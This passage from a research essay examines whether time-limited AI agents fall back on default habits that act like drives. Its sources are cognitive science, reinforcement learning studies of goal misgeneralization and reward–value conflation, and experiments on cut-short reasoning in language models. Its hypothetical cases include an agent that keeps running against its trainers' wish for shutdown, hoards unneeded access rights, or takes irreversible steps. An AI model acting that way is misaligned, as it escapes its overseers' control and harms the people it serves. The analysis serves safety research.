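|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (just above 0 in the last column) | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| 1.10 | 50% | 75% | 0% |
| 2 | 71% | 88% | 61% |
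| 3 | 87% | 95% | 85% |

P needs re-optimizing because it is the average of the robot's own actions. If a low β makes the robot charge more often on the fourth job, P(recharge) rises, and the higher P makes it charge more often still. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Lai and Gershman mention as a way to find the best policy, updates π and P in turn until neither changes. In this example, the robot ends up charging on all four jobs whenever β is below about 1.10. Liu and Gershman (2025), in *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, explain that a policy that can use almost no information about the state does best by always taking the action with the highest value across all states.

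An agent's training determines which version applies. If the robot learned its jobs without time pressure and the cut-off is a surprise, its habits are already fixed and the first results column is the better guide. If it learned under the same tight limits, its habits may have adjusted to them, as in the last column. It would then be useless on the fourth job but right on the other three, so someone who looked only at its average score might not notice a problem.

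The theory measures how much a policy depends on the state by its policy complexity. This is the mutual information between states and actions, or the average number of bits of information that the state provides about the action. A robot that gets all four jobs right has a complexity of 0.81 bits, and one that always charges has zero. Researchers can test the theory's prediction that, under time pressure, people's policy complexity falls and their mistakes lean toward the most common action.

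### People under time pressure

Lai and Gershman tested this online with 200 people, who learned which of three keys to press for each of three images. The same key was best for two of the images, so it was the most common right answer. People had two seconds to respond in one block of trials and one second in another.

When people had one second to respond, their policy complexity and the reward they earned each fell by about half a standard deviation. They also pressed the common key more often for the third image, where another key was better, by about a third of a standard deviation. They did not become more likely to press a less common wrong key for the other two images, which would have happened if haste had only made them careless. But their choices became more random overall, so the shift toward the common key explains only some of their mistakes.

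A second sign of the same bias came from a task where everyone had two seconds. For two of the images, two keys worked equally well, and people preferred the key that also worked for the remaining image.

The one-second limit applied while people were still learning the keys, so they may have learned a simpler policy from the start instead of learning the full one and failing to use it in time. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that their experiment cannot distinguish these two possibilities. This matters for a timeout default because a drive that shows only at the cut-off would have to exist unseen beforehand.

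*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment by Hardwick and colleagues that deals with this better. One group practiced matching four images to four keys for 4,000 trials over four days, while another practiced only until they knew the keys. Both groups then learned a new version in which two of the keys had switched places. When people had very little time, the first group pressed the old keys more often than the second. With more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ. The old habit had remained, but it affected people's choices only when they were short of time.

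Frölich and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 100 people and a time limit of 600 milliseconds. A learned sequence of key presses biased participants' choices toward the next key in the sequence, more strongly in those who had learned it better.

The closest parallel to a generally useful resource is in the experiment by Liu and Gershman, which used six images and seven keys. Each image had one best key, and the seventh key gave a small reward for every image. People had two seconds, one second or half a second to respond. The less time they had, the more often they chose this safe key. Unlike charging on the robot's fourth job, which earns nothing, the safe key always gave a reward. People also lost a point if they missed the deadline, so a quick and safe answer was often sensible.

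Pressing a key in these tasks does not give a person energy, keep them alive or leave more options open, so the results cannot show a drive toward any of these, but they do show that time pressure can push choices toward actions that are usually right. Lai and Gershman also mention evidence that people sometimes prefer complex policies, for instance in games without a set reward, perhaps because such policies give them more control. Such a person might try to keep fewer options open when hurried, because a complex policy takes longer to carry out.

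The formula applies less clearly to machines. In the theory, people need time to read an action out of a compressed memory, so a shorter limit lets through less information about the state. A neural network usually computes its action probabilities in one pass of fixed length. If the goal is among its inputs and the network has learned to use it, stopping a later search does not remove the goal. A cut-off should lower β mainly when the machine needs deliberation to work out what the goal requires. For example, the robot may be given its destination but still have to calculate whether half a battery is enough to get there.

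### Do the training tasks share the step?

The argument depends on the figure of 0.75, which was an assumption. If charging came first in only one job in four, the same averaging would give the robot a habit of going direct. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that resources and continued operation help with most goals. Whether it supports the assumption depends on how much it can predict, which two philosophers have examined.

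David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain means would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue those means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He mainly argues against the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. That claim is much stronger than anything at issue here, but his objections to the usual evidence also apply to weaker claims.

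Much of that evidence consists of theorems that count reward functions. Alexander Turner and colleagues published the best known one in 2021. Shuffling any assignment of rewards among the states in every possible way gives a set of reward functions. Under certain conditions, at least as many functions in that set favor an action that leaves more options open as favor one that leaves fewer. A shut-down agent stays shut down, so in this sense most reward functions favor staying on.

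Thorstad replies that such a count is little evidence of what a particular agent will do, because training does not produce goals by shuffling values among outcomes. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives another possible set of values, but he was never close to having it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favor crime, but it makes him hardly any more likely to commit a crime.

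He also proposes a case he calls Dreamland. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland. If that is right, designers have an easy way to keep agents out of trouble. But if a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like being shut down, counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

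Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He imagines an agent whose goals we know nothing about, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the one it values. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the larger one. Most real choices, though, give up some possibilities to gain others. For these, he proves that no complete ranking of options by power can always predict which option the agent is more likely to choose.

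The proof uses an example with four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. The alternative lets it raise any single outcome to a 1/2 chance, leaving the others with 1/6 each. If the agent thinks one outcome is terrible and the rest are fine, it prefers the first option, because the second leaves a 1/6 chance of the terrible outcome. If it wants only one outcome, it prefers the second, which gives that outcome a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Each option gives a kind of power, and which kind an agent wants depends on its goals. Tarsney concludes that to predict the choice, we may need to know a good deal about the process that produced those goals.

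For a default policy, that process is training. If charging comes first in three quarters of the training jobs, the default will learn to charge, whether or not charging would help with most of the goals we can imagine. These doubts about convergence therefore don't rule out the policy route. The convergence thesis also gives it little support, because finding out which steps a particular set of training tasks shares requires looking at the tasks and counting.

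Training on many tasks could produce a default with or without a general drive, depending on which behavior is common across the tasks. If nearly all of an agent's jobs ended with it handing back its access and stopping, it would learn to do that by default. Training on the thirty games in DMLab-30 produced a default of moving forward.

### A habit before a drive

Even with the right mix of tasks, averaging first produces a habit. Suppose the charger stood to the left in half of the training buildings and to the right in the others. A default that saw nothing would learn to turn left about as often as right, and it would have no tendency to charge. To learn that, it has to see where the charger is. A default that sees the charger but not the destination can go to the charger even when it is in a new corner, which looks more like a drive. Designers may therefore want to control what a default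 can see, because that affects what it learns.

The default would still fail the stricter tests for a terminalized drive. If a default that isn't given the destination heads for the charger on the fourth job, this is not evidence of persistence. Like the robot with the broken battery gauge, it lacks the information that charging is useless there. The default network of Moskovitz and colleagues is a harder case because it receives the goal cue but has learned to ignore it. The complete agent could use the cue, but the default network left in control could not.

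The other test is generalization, and the averaging does not guarantee that a default will pursue an unfamiliar kind of battery. It might do so if training had included many sources of energy with little in common except their use. The shortest rule that covers chargers, sockets, spare batteries and solar panels may be to seek energy, and a penalty on complexity favors short rules. More varied training could therefore turn a set of separate habits into something closer to a drive, but the experiments on learned defaults did not test this conjecture.

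### Small mistakes that add up

A single mistaken default action usually matters little, because the agent will soon plan again. If the robot turns toward its charger by default and the planner finishes a second later, the robot turns back.

Over many decisions, it matters which mistakes the default makes. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 decisions on jobs like the fourth, where charging is useless, and a time limit cuts off 2 percent of them, so the default decides 200 times. At β = 0 with P fixed, it charges needlessly 150 times and goes direct, which is the only right action, 50 times. A default that picks at random among four actions also goes direct 50 times, but its 150 mistakes are split evenly among needless charging and two other actions. Both defaults are right a quarter of the time, but the first charges three times as often as the second.

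These figures are for the worst case. If the four kinds of job were equally common, only about 50 cut-offs would involve the fourth kind, and the needless charges would drop to about 38 and 13. If the robot had time to deliberate enough to bring β to 3, it would charge needlessly about 26 times in the original 200 cut-offs.

Whether such mistakes add up depends on their lasting effects. A needless trip to the charger delays the robot and leaves it with a fuller battery. Once the planner works again, it sends the robot to its destination, so the only lasting harm is the delay. The same holds for any step that the agent can easily undo and has a reason to undo, as long as it gets enough time to think before the next cut-off.

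An agent may have no reason to undo a step even when it easily could. Suppose a software agent's default is to request extra access rights whenever it runs out of time, because most of its training jobs needed them. Keeping an unused right doesn't hurt the agent's performance on its current task, so even a flawless planner that optimizes only for the task may not give it back. After running out of time 150 times, the agent could hold up to 150 rights it doesn't need, although it never planned to collect them. To prevent this, the task or the designers would have to penalize keeping unused rights or make them expire.

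Other steps cannot be undone at all, such as spending money that nobody will refund or deleting the only copy of a file to free up storage. If one needless step in a hundred is irreversible, an agent has about a 78 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible step in 150 needless steps, and about a 39 percent chance in 50.

The objection also assumes that cut-offs are rare and far apart. But an emergency or an overloaded computer may cause many in a row, with no completed deliberation in between to correct the first mistake. Some agents also rely on their fallback most of the time. At its best fixed setting, the *Pac-Man* planner of Muppidi and colleagues would use it more than 6,600 times in 10,000 moves.

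## When does a cached value work as a drive, and has this been seen in trained agents?

Storing values does not by itself turn a means into an end. Suppose the delivery robot has stored, for every position, battery level and job, exactly how much reward it can expect after each action. It can behave perfectly without planning by picking the action with the highest stored value. A cut-off doesn't reduce this robot's reward, because its planner would have chosen the same action. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, make a similar point about habits in people and animals. Given enough experience and no sudden change in anything that affects the reward, habits lead to the behavior that earns the most reward, and they take much less computation than planning.

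This is true even of a means with a very high value. In the three-state model of Marklund and colleagues, again with a goal reward of 20 and a 1/100 chance of leaving the common state, an agent that follows accurate stored values will head for the intermediate state but won't stay there. The intermediate state's value is 18.6 above the common state's, and the goal's is 19.8 above it, so moving on is worth about 1.2 more than waiting another step.

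A cached value can send the robot to its charger at the wrong time only if the value is wrong for the present decision. This may happen because the world has changed since the robot learned the value, because the value is an average over jobs that call for different actions, or because the robot trained on a reward that already included the charger's usefulness, so that its values count it twice.

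### A value that is out of date

A cached value records how rewarding an action has been, but not why. Gershman and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Adams, who trained rats to press a lever for food, then removed the lever and paired the food with illness so that the rats no longer valued it. When the lever came back, moderately trained rats left it alone, while extensively trained rats kept pressing. Illness had never followed a press, so the cached value of pressing would still have been high. A rat that chose by looking ahead to the food would have stopped.

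This procedure is outcome devaluation. An action is goal-directed if it stops when its outcome becomes worthless, and habitual if it continues. Reinforcement learning has a matching distinction between model-based agents, which work out consequences from a model of the world, and model-free agents, which rely on stored values. *Predictive representations* (2024) adds that other factors matter besides the amount of training. Rats also tend to stay goal-directed in complex tasks and tend to become habitual when researchers disrupt the prefrontal cortex.

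People can miss changes in much the same way. Gershman and colleagues cite research in which most people, after nine runs through a virtual maze, overlooked half of the shortcuts that later became available.

A rat may keep pressing a lever for food it doesn't want. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, describe animals with damage to the brain network behind goal-directed action, some of which kept working for food they would not eat. These animals seem to have had a habit of pressing without a drive toward the food. An animal with a terminalized drive would also pursue the devalued food by other routes. Devaluation alone can't distinguish a habit from a terminalized drive, because either would keep the animal pressing the lever. Testing the robot therefore requires moving the charger as well as filling the battery.

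What the robot has stored also matters. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, contrast two accounts of habit. In the classic one, a cue triggers a response. In the account from reinforcement learning, the cue brings up a stored value for each action, and the agent compares them. If the corner triggers a left turn, the robot will turn left whatever its other options are. If the robot has instead stored values of −2.5 for turning left and −2 for going straight ahead, it will go straight ahead.

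Neither of these would make the robot go to the charger after it had been moved to a new corner. The robot would do that only if the value were attached to the charger itself, so that the value rose wherever the camera detected one. Such a cached value can work much like a drive, because it affects choices in places where the robot has no practiced movement.

Balleine and Dezfouli give several reasons for caution about devaluation tests. Researchers usually call an action a habit when they find no difference between animals whose outcome was devalued and a control group, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. An animal may also keep pressing a lever because its planning has gone wrong, either because it is confused or because it has forgotten which action earns which food.

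They also point out that even heavily trained animals keep pressing only while it delivers nothing. If each press delivers the spoiled food, they soon stop. The robot could correct its charger value in the same way if it kept learning on the job and charging had a downside. But if its designers have frozen its network, an outdated value will stay outdated and may affect the action at every cut-off.

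Researchers could run the same test on a machine. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) outlines two ways to devalue an outcome for a trained agent. Researchers can set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or they can tell the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The paper also warns that devaluation tasks are simple enough to solve in many ways, so an agent may pass without planning.

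### A value averaged over different jobs

A value can be wrong for the present job even if nothing has changed since training. Suppose the robot has four equally common jobs, and only one, with a distant destination, requires charging first. Going direct on that job drains the battery and strands the robot, for a penalty of 100. On each of the other three, a trip to the charger wastes four steps, for a penalty of 4. If the cache holds one number for charging and one for going direct, regardless of the job, then charging has an average penalty of 3 and going direct has an average penalty of 25, so the robot will charge every time.

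A cached policy trained on the same jobs could do the opposite. If it copied how often each first step was right, it would go direct three times out of four. So the value route can work through even a step that is rarely needed, if leaving it out is sometimes disastrous. Energy and operability fit this description well, because a robot with a dead battery can't finish any job.

If the robot doesn't know which job it has, charging is a sensible precaution, and a planner with the same information would choose it too. The average misleads the robot only when the robot has been given its destination but its cache ignores it. A network could learn to ignore the destination if the training jobs seldom gave it a reason to distinguish between destinations. The planner would then correct the mistake whenever it had time, but if planning were cut off, the robot would act on the uncorrected value.

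The size of the mistake depends on the penalty for stranding in training. If that penalty were only 10, the average penalty for going direct would be 2.5, and the robot would no longer prefer the charger. Designers who have good reasons to set a very high penalty for running out of power may therefore also be raising the stored value of every socket in the building.

### A reward that already contains value

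An out-of-date or averaged value affects an agent with the right reward. Marklund and colleagues study what happens when the reward itself is wrong because someone has mixed value into it. They call this conflation. Let r be the true reward, V* the value of each state under the best policy, and r̂ the proxy reward that the agent maximizes. The proxy conflates reward and value if, for some positive number c and some constant k,

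c r̂ + k = (1 − λ)r + λV*

The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy, so they don't change which policy is best. The degree of conflation, λ, is greater than 0 and at most 1. (It is unrelated to the penalty weight that Moskovitz and colleagues also call λ.) At λ = 1, the agent receives each state's value as though it were a reward.

In the three-state model, an agent that always tries to move on reaches the goal only about once every 102 steps, because it spends an average of 100 of them in the common state. That is why a proxy reward of 1 for the intermediate state, instead of −1, was enough to keep the agent there.

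That change in the proxy was arbitrary, but we can calculate from the definition how much conflation it takes to trap the agent. If we set the common state's proxy reward to zero, the intermediate state's proxy reward is about −0.02 at λ = 0.05, and the agent still does better by moving on. At λ = 0.10, the intermediate state's reward is about 0.96, and the agent stays. The agent's choice switches at a λ of about 0.061. The table gives the switching point for other goal rewards M and other chances ε of leaving the common state.

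| M | ε | Average steps per visit to the goal | λ above which the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/2 | 4 | 63% |
| 20 | 1/100 | 102 | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 1/100 | 102 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,002 | 0.2% |

Marklund and colleagues prove the general pattern in their first theorem. For any minimum degree of conflation, however small, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximizes the proxy will earn a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

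They identify two conditions that make slight conflation so harmful. The environment has high-reward states that the agent can't visit often, and high-value states that it can visit often but where the reward is well below average. The top row of the table shows why the first condition matters. When the agent can return to the goal every four steps, it takes a great deal of conflation to make waiting nearby look better. *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent stayed at the top of a ladder, is at the opposite extreme. Reaching the key lets the agent complete the level, which ends the game, so it can never collect that reward twice.

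The delivery robot could meet both conditions. It can deliver only when there is a parcel, but it can sit at the charger all day, with a penalty of one per step while a parcel is waiting. If its designers added a small bonus for charging to speed up training, they would have to check that the robot couldn't earn more reward by staying there.

Conflation can also arise without anyone adding a bonus. Many methods learn a reward from people's choices between short clips of behavior, and assume that people judge only the reward within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider where the agent ends up, since ending near the goal is better than ending far away. They prove that if each clip shows a single step, the two clips in a pair start from the same state, and there is enough data linking all the states, the method will learn V* itself, up to a constant, which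 corresponds to λ = 1. With ε = 1/100, a goal worth just over 1.01 is enough to trap the agent in the intermediate state. A goal worth less than 1 isn't worth the step needed to reach it, so practically every goal worth pursuing would produce the trap.

Longer clips would give a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect that their exact formula will rarely hold in practice, and their theorem covers only the three-state model. They argue that the same problem could appear wherever their two conditions hold, but leave a more general theorem to later work.

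One of their hypothetical examples concerns operability. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down. Steps toward shutdown then have a high value, and a reward function learned from people's choices may reward the agent for taking those steps. The agent could get more reward by staying on and collecting it indefinitely than by finishing the shutdown. It would have a drive to keep running, even though its trainers wanted it off and no further task required it to run. This differs from Omohundro's account, in which an agent protects itself because doing so serves some other goal.

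These results all concern an agent that maximizes a wrong reward with as much time as it needs, so applying them to timeout defaults is an inference. The planner would share the error, as with the agent on the ladder, so cutting off planning might make no difference.

If the reward were right but the fallback treated stored values as rewards, conflation would appear only at a cut-off. For example, a programmer might write a quick fallback routine that scores a path by adding up the cached values of every state along it, instead of adding only the last state's value. In the three-state model, staying in the intermediate state would then score 18.6 per step, while going to the goal and back would average about 0.4. The full planner would still go to the goal. This error is hypothetical, but it shows how accurate values could produce a drive in the default alone.

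Designers may also have reason to reward a means to a goal on purpose. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention a finding by Singh and colleagues that agents with little experience or computing power often earn more true reward when they train on a proxy. Marklund and colleagues mention a similar explanation of why evolution gave animals a desire for food and play, which are only indirectly related to reproduction. An agent that is often short of time might therefore perform better with a built-in drive to reach its charger. A designer could reasonably create that drive with a reward bonus if the robot can't collect the bonus repeatedly, or if idling at the charger loses more reward than the bonus adds.

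An action's advantage can be safer to treat as reward than value is. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Knox and colleagues on advantage, which is the action's value minus the value of the best action in the same state. In the three-state model, staying in the intermediate state has an advantage of about −1.2 and moving on has an advantage of zero, so an agent that maximizes advantage moves on. This works when the advantages are exact, but when Knox and colleagues used a learned approximation, their agents performed poorly in a set of test environments.

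### Agents that collected too many shields and keys

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, built a game in which protection is useful at first and useless later. A 14-by-14 grid holds five apples, five monsters and five shields. The agent earns 1 point for an apple and loses 1 point for meeting a monster without a shield. A shield earns nothing, but when a monster catches an agent that has one, the monster and the shield both disappear.

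Some agents trained on games of 25 steps and others on games of 100 or 200 steps, and all were then tested on games of 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so agents trained on short games seldom met a situation where a shield was useless. In the test games, agents often destroyed every monster, but those trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields afterward. They ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, agents trained on 100 or 200 steps picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

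The agents trained on short games could tell when shields were no longer useful, because the network received the whole grid, including any remaining monsters. They seem to have used this information to some extent, since their behavior fell between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. This is fairly good evidence that an agent can keep seeking something it once needed as a means after it stops being useful. The shields are similar to a resource, but they protected the agent's score rather than its existence, since the game continued after a collision.

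A likely explanation is that training averaged the value of a shield over situations that nearly all included monsters. The agents trained on 100-step games support this, because their longer games included quiet stretches and they behaved almost exactly like the agents trained on 200-step games. But Shah and colleagues counted what the agents picked up and did not examine their stored values, so the behavior could also have come from the policy. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal is called *goal misgeneralization*, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method meant to reduce it.

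Langosco and colleagues ran the surplus-key experiment that Ngo and colleagues describe. The boxes were chests in a maze, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. During the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. This delayed the reward for that chest, and the agent's training objective gives less weight to later rewards.

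The agent was sometimes distracted by keys it already had. The game displays the agent's inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown there while a chest was still closed.

The agent's network turns a picture of the game into a move in one pass, without searching or remembering earlier pictures. In this respect it resembles the fallback policy of a planner that has run out of time. But Langosco and colleagues did not interrupt a planner or compare the agent with one that could deliberate. Their experiment is direct evidence that a learned policy can keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful, but only indirect evidence about what happens when planning is cut short.

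A simple learned rule could also explain the agent's behavior without a drive. Keys were scarce in training, so a rule such as "collect every key you see" worked about as well as one that counted the chests, and it was probably easier to learn. Keys also appeared more steadily than rewards did, which Langosco and colleagues suggest as one reason the agent learned to pursue them. On this view, the agent learned a crude stand-in for its task and had no tendency to gather things that open chests.

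The agent's pursuit of the keys in the inventory display fits this explanation. It already had those keys and could not pick them up again, so pursuing them would make no sense for an agent seeking the means to open chests. An agent that responds to the shape of a key, however, would go after one anywhere on the screen. The agent also wasn't repeating a fixed series of movements, because it found keys throughout mazes it had never seen. It seems to have had something like a narrow drive toward things that look like keys.

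A step that was once useful can persist without any stored value. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked examples in which the model had to ask a user for two unknown numbers and then calculate an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked unnecessary questions such as "What's 6?" before answering, even though the prompt had told it to give the answer once it had all the values. Gopher received no reward for asking questions in this task, and it may have just continued the pattern of the examples. The agent with the keys could similarly be continuing patterns from its training.

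Shah and colleagues' definition does not require a "desire" or an inner representation of a goal. The distinction between a crude stand-in and a drive becomes important when the agent meets a resource it has never used, because only a drive toward what keys are for would extend to that resource. The distinction may not be needed to predict what the agent will do in the same mazes.

### Stored values and actions can disagree

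The value route also depends on what the agent has stored, which can't be reliably inferred from its behavior. Langosco and colleagues examined both the actor, which chose their agents' moves, and the critic, which estimated value. They did this in *CoinRun*, a game in which an agent runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin in the test levels, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end.

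They then compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different parts of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. This is direct evidence that a trained agent's cached values can track something that used to accompany reward without tracking the reward itself.

But the actor did not follow these values. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable, the critic typically gave its highest estimate just to the left of the wall. An agent following those values would have stopped there or come back. The actor passed through the wall all 114 times it reached it and kept going right.

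The same trained agent could therefore have two different timeout defaults, depending on which part the fallback used. A fallback that used the actor would run on through the wall, while one that chose moves by the critic's estimates would stay beside it. Likewise, the robot's policy might favor the charger even though its stored values are accurate, or its stored values might be inflated without affecting its policy. In the keys-and-chests experiment, the actor chose the moves, so we can't tell from the surplus keys whether the critic overvalued them.

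### What would separate a drive from a crude rule

An experiment could settle much of this by changing what opens the chests. Suppose an agent trains with keys, cards and levers, then learns in a separate set of mazes that an unfamiliar round object also opens chests. The test mazes contain far more of these objects than chests, along with key-shaped decorations that open nothing. If the agent collects surplus round objects and leaves the decorations alone, that would be evidence of a drive to collect whatever opens chests. An agent with a rule to collect things that look like keys would take the decorations and leave the round objects.

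The separate mazes would need fewer round objects than chests, as in the original training, so that the agent had a reason to value round objects. But the experimenter would also have to check that the agent did not learn a new rule about round objects in these mazes. One way would be to keep the training there so short that an agent without earlier training on keys, cards and levers would learn nothing useful from it.

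The experimenter should also ensure that collecting surplus objects substantially reduces the agent's reward. Langosco and colleagues discounted reward by only 0.1 percent per step, so a detour of 50 steps reduced the value of a later chest by about 5 percent. An agent that makes such a detour may have only a weak preference for keys. Longer detours, or a small penalty for each object, would better measure how strong the preference is. The agent must also be able to use the number of remaining chests in some other decision, such as when to leave the maze. Otherwise, its mistake could come from failing to count.

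Finally, to test whether cached values cause the behavior at a cut-off, the experimenter could add a planner that uses the critic's estimates and stop it after different numbers of steps. Suppose the agent collects surplus keys after a short search but not after a long one. If cached values are the cause, correcting only the critic's estimates for surplus keys should stop the collecting after a short search too. If it doesn't, the preference probably lies in the policy that proposes the moves.

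## Do language models show more or less of these drives when their reasoning is cut short?

A researcher can stop a game-playing agent's planner after a set number of steps and see what the agent chooses. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to switch off or shorten its written reasoning and compare its choices with those it makes after reasoning in full. Several studies have made similar comparisons, but they measured whether models refused harmful requests or held out for a larger reward, not whether they tried to gain resources, keep running or keep their options open. Other studies told models that they faced replacement, scarcity or a missed deadline. These come closer to testing such drives, but the models could still reason freely, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of cutting reasoning short.

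### Less reasoning and more pressure

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model. A program could cut off the model's reasoning after 200 tokens without warning, so that the model reasons less about the same input. Alternatively, the robot's operator could tell the model that the customer will cancel the contract unless the parcel arrives within ten minutes, without limiting its reasoning. The operator would then be applying pressure, which means giving the model information about a deadline, a shortage or a threat.

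If the robot's choices change more than chance would explain after silent cut-offs, the lost reasoning must be responsible. The message about the contract, however, may change the robot's choices by changing which action is best. A threat can do the same. If someone plans to switch the robot off before it delivers the parcel, staying on may be the only way to finish the job, so even an agent without a terminalized drive would have a reason to resist.

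Limited reasoning and time pressure often occur together. The students who had 700 milliseconds for each choice had little time to plan and knew it. Pressure can even cause a model to reason less. When Wu and colleagues asked models to hurry, the models ended their reasoning almost at once. An experiment has to vary the two separately to show which one matters.

### Switching the reasoning off

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. A tag in the prompt switches thinking off by making the model leave its reasoning section empty. The researchers gave the models harmful requests, had GPT-4.1 score each response on a five-point scale, and counted scores of 3 or more as harmful. They also tested the models on math problems.

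| Model | Harmful responses, thinking on | Harmful responses, thinking off | Math accuracy, thinking on | Math accuracy, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.94% | 15.39% | 35.09% | 8.33% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.72% | 9.76% | 43.14% | 15.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.12% | 7.63% | 42.86% | 11.67% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14.10% | 7.41% | 42.11% | 41.67% |

All four models gave harmful responses more often with thinking on, and Qwen3-32B did so three times as often. Thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-30B-A3B's rate of harmful responses but hardly changed its math score, so the increase doesn't seem to be just a side effect of solving problems better. Yan and colleagues suggest that long reasoning leads a model to focus on how to carry out a request, for example by planning a detailed tutorial, and overlook the reasons for refusing it.

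They also identified several shortcuts in the models' reasoning, such as looking for confirmation of a first idea without re-examining it. When they started eight models' reasoning with a sentence that committed the model to one of these shortcuts, harmful responses rose by about 10 percent on average. If hurried models take such shortcuts more often, a little reasoning could be worse than none, but this is a guess because the experiment did not vary how much time the models had.

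A thorough answer to a harmful request may score higher for harm than a vague one, so thinking could raise these rates partly by making the answers more complete. The comparison of thinking on and off also covers only one model family.

These results may not carry over to a cut-off for another reason. Yan and colleagues studied the attention heads in Qwen3-4B, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. With thinking off, some heads focused on the empty reasoning section, and disabling them reduced signs of refusal more than disabling random heads did. So the empty section seems to help the model refuse. If a program interrupts the model's reasoning halfway, the section contains unfinished text instead, and these heads may not work the same way. The model might then refuse less often than it would with thinking off.

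### Cutting the reasoning partway

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested both conditions on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 2,500 harmful prompts that a model should refuse and 2,885 harmless ones that it should answer. Four classifier programs labeled each response as a refusal or not.

To compare thinking on and off, they generated 32 responses to each prompt in each condition and recorded what the majority did. The result stayed the same for 70 to 97 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt. Where thinking changed the result, three of the four models became more compliant with both harmful and harmless prompts. This agrees with what Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, refused more of both. Thinking did not make any of the four better at telling harmful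 prompts from harmless ones.

The experiment with truncated reasoning is closer to a timeout default. For each prompt, Ri and colleagues generated eight chains of reasoning, cut each one at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of its length, and generated eight final responses from every cut. If q is the share of those eight responses that refuse, their measure of disagreement is the average of

4q(1 − q)

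This disagreement score is 0 when all eight responses agree and 1 when half of them refuse. Eight coin flips would give 0.875 on average. At the 20 percent cut, all four models already scored below 0.2, and disagreement fell further at later cuts. A single cut where one of the eight responses differs scores 0.44, so at most cuts the responses must have been nearly or completely unanimous.

Strictly, this shows only that responses from the same cut agree with one another. A model could refuse eight times out of eight after a fifth of its reasoning and comply eight times out of eight at the end, and it would still score 0 at both points. Another of their experiments partly addresses this. They looked for places where the written reasoning switched between leaning toward refusal and leaning toward compliance, then generated 100 final responses from just before the switch and 100 from just after.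 In about 74 percent of cases, at least 95 of the 100 responses from before the switch already went the same way. In those cases the model appeared to be still deciding, but it would nearly always have given the same kind of answer if it had stopped there.

Ri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse or comply, using its internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. A classifier given only the first word did little better than chance. The internal state therefore contains information about the outcome very early, but this does not prove that the outcome is already fixed. The state might mostly reflect how dangerous the prompt looks, which would predict a refusal even if the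 model decided later.

These results concern refusal, which developers train directly and which often depends on a danger visible in a single message. Whether an agent should seek more resources depends on its job and on what it already has. The delivery robot's model could decide within its first few tokens whether to refuse a harmful order and still need a page of reasoning to decide whether to charge its battery.

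### Making an agent question itself

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, added deliberation, whereas the other experiments removed it. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a reward of 1 and end the episode, or wait. If it waited to the end, it received 2. In some runs, the agent had to use a tool for asking itself questions, and in others the tool was optional.

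Across 84,540 runs with eight models, roughly one agent in six gave in early. Making the questions compulsory multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 1.10. This is a small effect. If agents had a 1 percent chance of giving in at each step, the increase would raise the share that gave in before the end from about 18.2 percent to 19.8 percent. Telling an agent to act as a child instead of an adult multiplied its odds of giving in by 8.65.

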